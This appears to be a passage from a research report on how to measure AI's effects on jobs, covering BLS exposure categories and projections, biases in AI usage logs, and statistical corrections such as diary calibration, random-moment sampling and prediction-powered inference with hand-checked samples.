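Observed exposure agrees slightly with the job projections of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Massenkoff and McCrory treat this as some validation because the BLS made its projections independently, but the two aren't fully independent. According to BLS slides, its staff used published exposure scores, including those of Eloundou and colleagues, to identify the occupations that generative AI was most likely to affect. Those scores also help determine observed exposure. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) illustrates the BLS approach with case studies of individual occupations.

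The 2023 ratings alone don't correlate with the projections, so the shared scores can't explain all of the agreement, and the Claude data must add something. The data may simply pick out clerical and customer service jobs that were already declining for other reasons. TechInformed reports that the BLS expects the number of data entry keyers to fall by 26% by 2035, but attributes this partly to mobile data capture and software that reads printed text.

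The projections may also be slow to reflect AI's effects. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics says it assumes technology will progress much as it has in the past and adjusts for new developments only when the evidence is convincing. Massenkoff and McCrory note that past official forecasts usually got the direction right but added little beyond a straight-line extrapolation. Agreement with the projections is therefore weak evidence that an exposure score will predict job losses.

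In August 2026, the BLS also published its own exposure ranking, which sorts occupations into low, moderate, high and very high. It combines five sources, of which three estimate theoretical exposure and two use records from Claude and Microsoft Copilot. Testing observed exposure against these categories is therefore partly circular, because both draw on Claude's records.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) states that a category is not an estimate of how many workers AI will replace. "Very high" means only that an occupation is more exposed than others. The document also describes the limits of its five sources. The theoretical sources consider only what AI could do by mid-2023, and the usage sources may overrepresent early adopters. All five treat a job as a collection of independent tasks, activities or abilities, so they ignore bottlenecks.

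The BLS expects customer service representative jobs to fall by 5% by 2035 and web developer jobs to grow by nearly 4%, although both occupations are among the 206 in the top category.

Actual employment is a better test of job-loss forecasts than another projection. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports on 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, that the BLS had flagged as exposed to AI. Employment in these occupations fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. If they had grown at the same rate as total employment, they would have had about 100,000 more jobs. But one year of data isn't enough to separate the effect of AI from older trends in secretarial and sales work.

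### Records from inside an AI company

Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research can draw on AI companies' records of their own work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind these estimates.

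A forecaster might fit an S-shaped curve to the two points, taking February's figure as 1%. The curve would have Claude leading 90% of the work about five and a half months after August. If the ratings were twice too high in both months, that date would be less than two months later, because growth is so fast. If only August's rating was twice too high, it would be more than three and a half months later. For this kind of forecast, keeping the rating standard the same over time matters more than getting the level right. If a new model rated work more generously than the old one, progress could look faster than it was.

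The curve is a stronger assumption than either rating. The later stages may go more slowly if people hand over the easiest work first, or faster if models improve.

The share of work that Claude leads is also a poor measure of how much faster research goes. If the 26% is a share of working time, and that work now takes people no time, research would go at most 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast, unless AI also speeds up the 74% that people lead. Like lines of code or merged pull requests, the share describes an early stage of production. A forecast of faster AI progress also requires an estimate of how many useful results the research produces.

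### Which way each error points

Some of these errors make AI's effects look too large and others too small, but they won't necessarily cancel out. This is because some affect estimates of productivity while others affect estimates of the number of exposed workers, and a forecast may use only one of these.

Records of current use are particularly likely to understate future exposure. Anthropic first found that 36% of occupations had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and by January 2026 the figure was 49%. Some of that increase comes from combining several samples, which picks up more of the rare tasks, so the earlier samples had missed tasks people were probably already using AI for.

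| Error | Likely direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Padded hours | Hours saved too high | The task seems to have taken longer without AI than it did |
| Hours left off the log | Hours saved too low | The task seems to have taken less time without AI than it did |
| Too much time logged as paperwork | Exposure too high | AI helps more with paperwork than with physical work |
| Traces that miss work away from the screen | Exposure too high | AI can do little of the missing work |
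| Specialist work labeled as editing | Specialists' exposure too low | Their own tasks lose conversations |
| A minimum number of uses | Current and future exposure too low | Rare tasks score zero |
| Feasibility ratings from 2023 | Current and future exposure too low | Tasks that were out of reach in 2023 can't score |
| Records from one company's users | Too high for programmers' share of AI use, too low for lawyers' | Programmers favor Claude, and law firms buy specialized tools |
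| Workers whom AI has replaced | Job loss too low | They no longer have work conversations to record |
| Hidden AI use | Adoption too low | People don't admit to it in surveys |
| AI use to meet a target | Use too high | The extra use has little purpose |
| Checking and failed attempts outside the transcript | Productivity gain too high | The time with AI looks too short |
| Tasks nobody would have done without AI | Productivity gain too high | AI gets credit for saving time that nobody would have spent |
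| Random errors in exposure scores | Effect on jobs too small | Exposed and unexposed workers end up in the same group |
| Credit for unbuilt software | Either | The right amount is a matter of convention |
| Current use treated as a limit | Future exposure too low | Models improve and more people adopt them |

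## Which checks and corrections work?

In most corrections, researchers compare an easily collected record with a more accurate one for a small number of cases, then use the differences to adjust the rest. They can get more accurate working hours from diaries, and more accurate task labels by having people check them. Neither method corrects for workers who don't appear in the records.

### Calibrating hours with diaries

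Diaries are more accurate than recall estimates but expensive to collect and tedious to keep. Kan and Gershuny (2006), in *Infusing Time Diary Evidence into Panel Data*, used a small diary study to correct a large survey. The small study interviewed people in about 1,000 British households and had them keep a week-long diary in quarter-hour slots. The British Household Panel Survey, which by then covered about 9,000 households, had asked nearly the same interview questions but collected no diaries. Kan and Gershuny used the small study to estimate how interview answers predict diary time, then applied the result to the large survey:

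diary minutes per day = a + b × reported weekly hours + effects of other answers, such as age and housework.

They estimated one such equation for each of five activities that together fill the day, so the predictions always add up to 1,440 minutes. For work, study and related travel, b was 5.28 among men without children under 16, meaning that each extra weekly hour they reported added 5.28 minutes to their predicted average day. If their reports were exact, it would add 8.57 minutes (60 ÷ 7), so an extra reported hour corresponded to only about 37 minutes a week. If two otherwise similar men reported 40 and 50 hours, their calibrated weeks would differ by about six hours.

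Calibration adjusts reported hours whether people exaggerate or make random mistakes, so an analyst doesn't need to know which they did. But it works better for averages than for individuals. The equations explained 71% of the variation in men's diary time for work, but only 32% for routine housework. Predicted hours also vary less than real ones, so they will understate how many people work very long weeks. A later method, in *Calibrating time-use estimates for the British Household Panel Survey* (2013), gives each survey respondent the diary of a similar person, which should preserve more of the variation.

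The diary-keepers also have to resemble the people whose hours need correcting. In the small study, half the households owned computers by design, and the diaries date from 1999 to 2001. For AI exposure, the bigger problem is that the calibrated data put all paid work in one category. Researchers could use the data to correct the length of a lawyer's week, but not how the lawyer divides it between contracts and court. Correcting that split would require lawyers to keep diaries of their tasks.

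### Prompts at random moments

Random-moment sampling does measure the split between tasks. A phone or pager prompts workers at random times to record what they are doing, and a task's share of the answers estimates its share of working time. Nobody has to remember or add up hours. The random error is

standard error = √(share × (1 − share) ÷ number of answers).

With 400 answers, the estimate for a task that takes 20% of the time has a standard error of 2 percentage points, which is good enough for most purposes. For a task that takes 2% of the time, the standard error is 0.7 points, about a third of the estimate. Reducing it to 0.2 points would take 4,900 answers. Real studies need more, because answers from the same person tend to be alike.

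More prompts won't help if people ignore them when they are busy. The Australian nurses would have recorded documentation as 19% of their work, instead of the 8% that observers recorded, if they were 2.7 times as likely to answer prompts during paperwork as at other times. Researchers should count unanswered prompts and ask about them later the same day, and could also have an observer follow a few workers.

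### Correcting for known error rates

If an analyst knows how often a classifier makes mistakes, a simple formula can correct a task's share of AI use. The detection rate is the share of the task's conversations that the classifier labels correctly, and the false-positive rate is the share of other conversations that it wrongly gives the same label. Then

recorded share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate.

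Suppose a task makes up 2% of use, and the classifier has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The recorded share is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%, more than three times the true share. Only 27% of the conversations with the label belong there. Rearranging the formula gives

true share = (recorded share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate),

which is (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 2%. The correction works perfectly here because the assumed rates are exactly right. Small mistakes in them can ruin it:

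| Assumed detection rate | Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (correct) | 5% (correct) | 2.0% |
| 80% | 5% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 4% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 6% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 7% | −0.4% |

For a rare task, a ten-point error in the detection rate barely changes the corrected share, but a one-point error in the false positive rate changes it by more than half, and a two-point error makes it negative. For a task that makes up 40% of use, the same one-point error would move the corrected share by only 0.7 points.

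Measuring the false-positive rate precisely enough takes many checks. Checking 1,000 conversations that don't involve the task would leave the corrected share with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, even if the detection rate were known exactly. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 points would take about 16,000 checks.

A 5% false-positive rate is plausible for a catch-all category such as editing but too high for most categories. If each conversation gets one of 332 labels, the average false-positive rate can't be much above 0.3%. Rarer tasks need much lower rates. If a task's true share is 0.01%, a false-positive rate of 0.01% roughly doubles its measured share.

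Correcting for misclassification across all 332 activities at once would require 109,892 error rates, one for each way of mistaking one activity for another. The rates also have to be right for the group being studied. If the classifier mistakes lawyers' requests for editing more often than other people's, a correction based on all users will be wrong for lawyers.

### Hand-checking a random sample

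A safer approach is to have people label a random sample of conversations and use the differences from the machine's labels to correct the total. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version that makes no assumptions about how the machine works. With a later refinement, the estimate of a task's share is

λ × machine's share in the full log + (hand-labeled share in the sample − λ × machine's share in the sample).

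The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the estimate relies on the machine's labels. At 0, the estimate uses only the hand labels. At 1, it is the machine's figure for the whole log minus the machine's average error in a hand-labeled sample. Suppose the machine assigns 6.7% of a huge log to a task. In a random sample of 1,000 conversations, it assigns 6.9% to that task, while people assign 2.1%. The machine's average error is then 4.8 percentage points, so with λ at 1 the estimate is 6.7 − 4.8 = 1.9%.

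*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine is biased. But λ does affect the random error, and *PPI++* (2023) warns that inaccurate machine labels can make the result less precise than the hand labels alone. The earlier example shows how. These are the standard errors, in percentage points, with 1,000 hand checks and the same classifier:

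| True share of the task | Hand labels only | λ = 1 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 40% | 1.55 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The machine labels nearly halve the error for the common task. Relying on them fully makes the error 60% larger for the rare task, and even the best weight on them (λ of about 0.27) helps only a little. *PPI++* chooses λ automatically, so there is little reason to use the original version.

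For a rare task, choosing which conversations to check helps more. If people check 500 conversations that the machine labeled as the task and 500 that it didn't, and the analyst weights each group by its share of all conversations, the standard error falls to 0.23 points. With random sampling, people would have to check about 3,600 conversations to reach the same standard error.

Regressions need a correction too, for example when a researcher asks whether automated use is more common among younger workers. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a regression on labels that were 90% accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their remedy, design-based supervised learning, starts with a model that predicts the hand label from the machine's label and other information. It then replaces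 each conversation's label with

prediction + (hand label − prediction) ÷ chance of being checked.

The second part applies only to conversations that somebody checked. If people check one conversation in 100, a checked conversation with a prediction of 0.3 and a hand label of 1 gets a new label of 0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 0.01 = 70.3. That number is meaningless for a single conversation, but the averages are correct because each checked conversation represents 100. The researcher then runs the regression on the new labels. Researchers can check some kinds of conversation more often than others, provided that every conversation has a known chance of selection above zero.

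### When hand checks fail

Conversations that users chose to rate would be a poor sample to check, because nobody knows why those users responded. Microsoft's researchers had 100,000 rated Copilot conversations, but for this reason *Working with AI* relies mostly on a random sample. Old checks are also unreliable for new data. A sample from 2025 can't correct a log from late 2026 if people have since moved from chats to long agent sessions.

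Human checkers also make mistakes. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a second layer of checking, with an expert reviewing some of the hand-checked cases. The expert's decisions correct the human labels, which then correct the machine's. In their experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's decisions alone. The expert can concentrate on cases where the checkers disagree, but must also review some where they agree, because two people can make the same mistake.

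The corrected estimate is still only as good as the expert's reading of the conversation. If the machine, the checkers and the expert all label a banker's negotiating letter as editing, the estimate will be precise but will assign the work to the wrong occupation. The banker is probably the best person to ask what the letter was for.

### Linking, pooling and asking non-users

Linking a log to users' stated occupations solves part of this problem, because an analyst no longer has to guess a user's job from the text. The analyst can also measure how often people use AI for another occupation's tasks. According to Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026), such tasks made up nearly 19% of work-related requests at the smallest businesses, against roughly 16% at larger firms. OpenAI considers this consistent with small firms using AI to fill gaps in expertise,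 but people at small firms probably covered several jobs before chatbots too.

Linked samples become small when divided by occupation. Anthropic's linked survey included about 9,700 people, which would be about 12 per occupation if they were spread evenly over the 831 occupations in the official US projections. Privacy rules can then remove the small groups. In a large study of ChatGPT, researchers could see results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

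Pooling several companies' records makes the result less dependent on who prefers a particular product. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does a simple version of this in its exposure categories, ranking occupations from 0 to 1 on the Claude and Copilot measures separately and then taking the median, which for two numbers is the average. An occupation ranked 0.9 on one and 0.3 on the other gets 0.6, the same as one ranked 0.6 on both. Because the average hides this disagreement, it would be better to show both ranks as well.

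Pooling the conversations themselves would be more informative, but companies would have to agree on what to count, and someone would have to account for people who use several products. Even one company's figures can be incomplete. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals generally manage, with organizations' use on a separate page. Neither pooling the records nor reweighting them to match the workforce can add people who use no AI.

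Surveys can estimate how many workers use AI. In March 2026, 55% of US workers said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, according to the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). But 30% of those users hadn't used it in the previous week, so weekly use was about 39%. Either figure could be reported as the adoption rate. The question also counted voice recognition and other machine learning as AI, so the answers cover more than chatbots.

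Epoch AI's survey of 1,106 workers is closer to what exposure estimates need because it measured AI use among people who do each task. Rates ranged from 25% for maintaining records to 57% for the task with the most AI use. But a survey of that size can't give reliable rates for individual occupations, even if it starts with people's jobs, as Bick and colleagues' survey does.

Surveys and linked logs are most useful together. Suppose a survey finds that 30% of an occupation's 100,000 workers use AI. If a linked log shows that users in that occupation average one session a week on drafting reports, the occupation has about 30,000 such sessions a week. This estimate assumes that users of one company's product behave like users of another's, which pooled records could test.

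### What official agencies collect

US agencies collect much of the necessary information, but in separate datasets. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, explains that the Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey covers only whether firms use AI and whether they plan to. Its annual survey is more detailed, but the questions change between years. The bureau doesn't link either survey to its records of who works for which employer, and those records don't include occupations. Official data therefore can't show whether firms that adopt AI go on to employ fewer bookkeepers.

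O*NET's data are also limited. Beech reports that they average only 71 observations per occupation and that some date back to 2006. Correcting AI usage records won't fix task weights based on how people worked twenty years ago.

Official surveys can also be slow, and changes in their methods cause further problems. In April 2026, the Census Bureau released answers about AI that it had collected in June 2025, according to *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026). Allen reports growth in firms' AI adoption only up to September 2025 because the business survey changed its method later that year.

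The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reports that Congress has told the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track AI's effects on jobs, and that nine senators have named three surveys the bureau could extend, including the Current Population Survey. In June 2026, Senators Kelly, Banks and Young introduced a bill to improve federal data. It would add AI questions to the business survey every quarter for ten years, according to Senator Kelly's office (2026). Another bill would create a framework for AI companies to share aggregated usage data voluntarily.

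The Department of Labor is also seeking voluntary agreements with technology companies and other large employers. The Conference Board's *Policy Backgrounder* warns that firms with sensitive workforce effects may refuse to take part, which would leave out some of the most important cases. An AI supplement to the Current Population Survey, which the Foundation for American Innovation also proposes, looks more useful because it would reach non-users, record occupations and use the same sample as the official unemployment rate.

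Privacy also limits outside checks on the companies' own data. Microsoft can't release its Copilot conversations for legal and privacy reasons, so it publishes totals by activity and occupation. Outsiders can recalculate occupation scores from these totals, but they can't test whether the labels were right. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes the same problem with usage data in general. Independent checkers could label a random sample inside the company's secure system and publish only the number of errors for each task, though rare tasks might still have too few cases to publish.

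### What a study should report

The Bureau of Labor Statistics sets a good example by publishing the dates of its sources, the limits of its categories and the number of scores it had to fill in (211 of 4,155). A study that uses work logs or AI usage records should report at least the following:

- What it counts (hours, messages, conversations, sessions or people), over which dates, and which products and accounts it leaves out.
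- How many different people the records cover, and how their occupations compare with the workforce.
- Which classifier, prompt and version of O*NET it used, and whether a record can have more than one label.
- Detection and false-positive rates from a random hand-checked sample, separately for the tasks and groups that matter most to the result.
- How many records it couldn't match to a task or occupation, and what it did with them.
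- Where the task weights came from, and how the scores change with a different source.
- The minimum number of uses for a task to count, with results for a higher and a lower minimum.
- Whether the result is a level or only a ranking, and whether anyone measured adoption, time saved or job loss directly.
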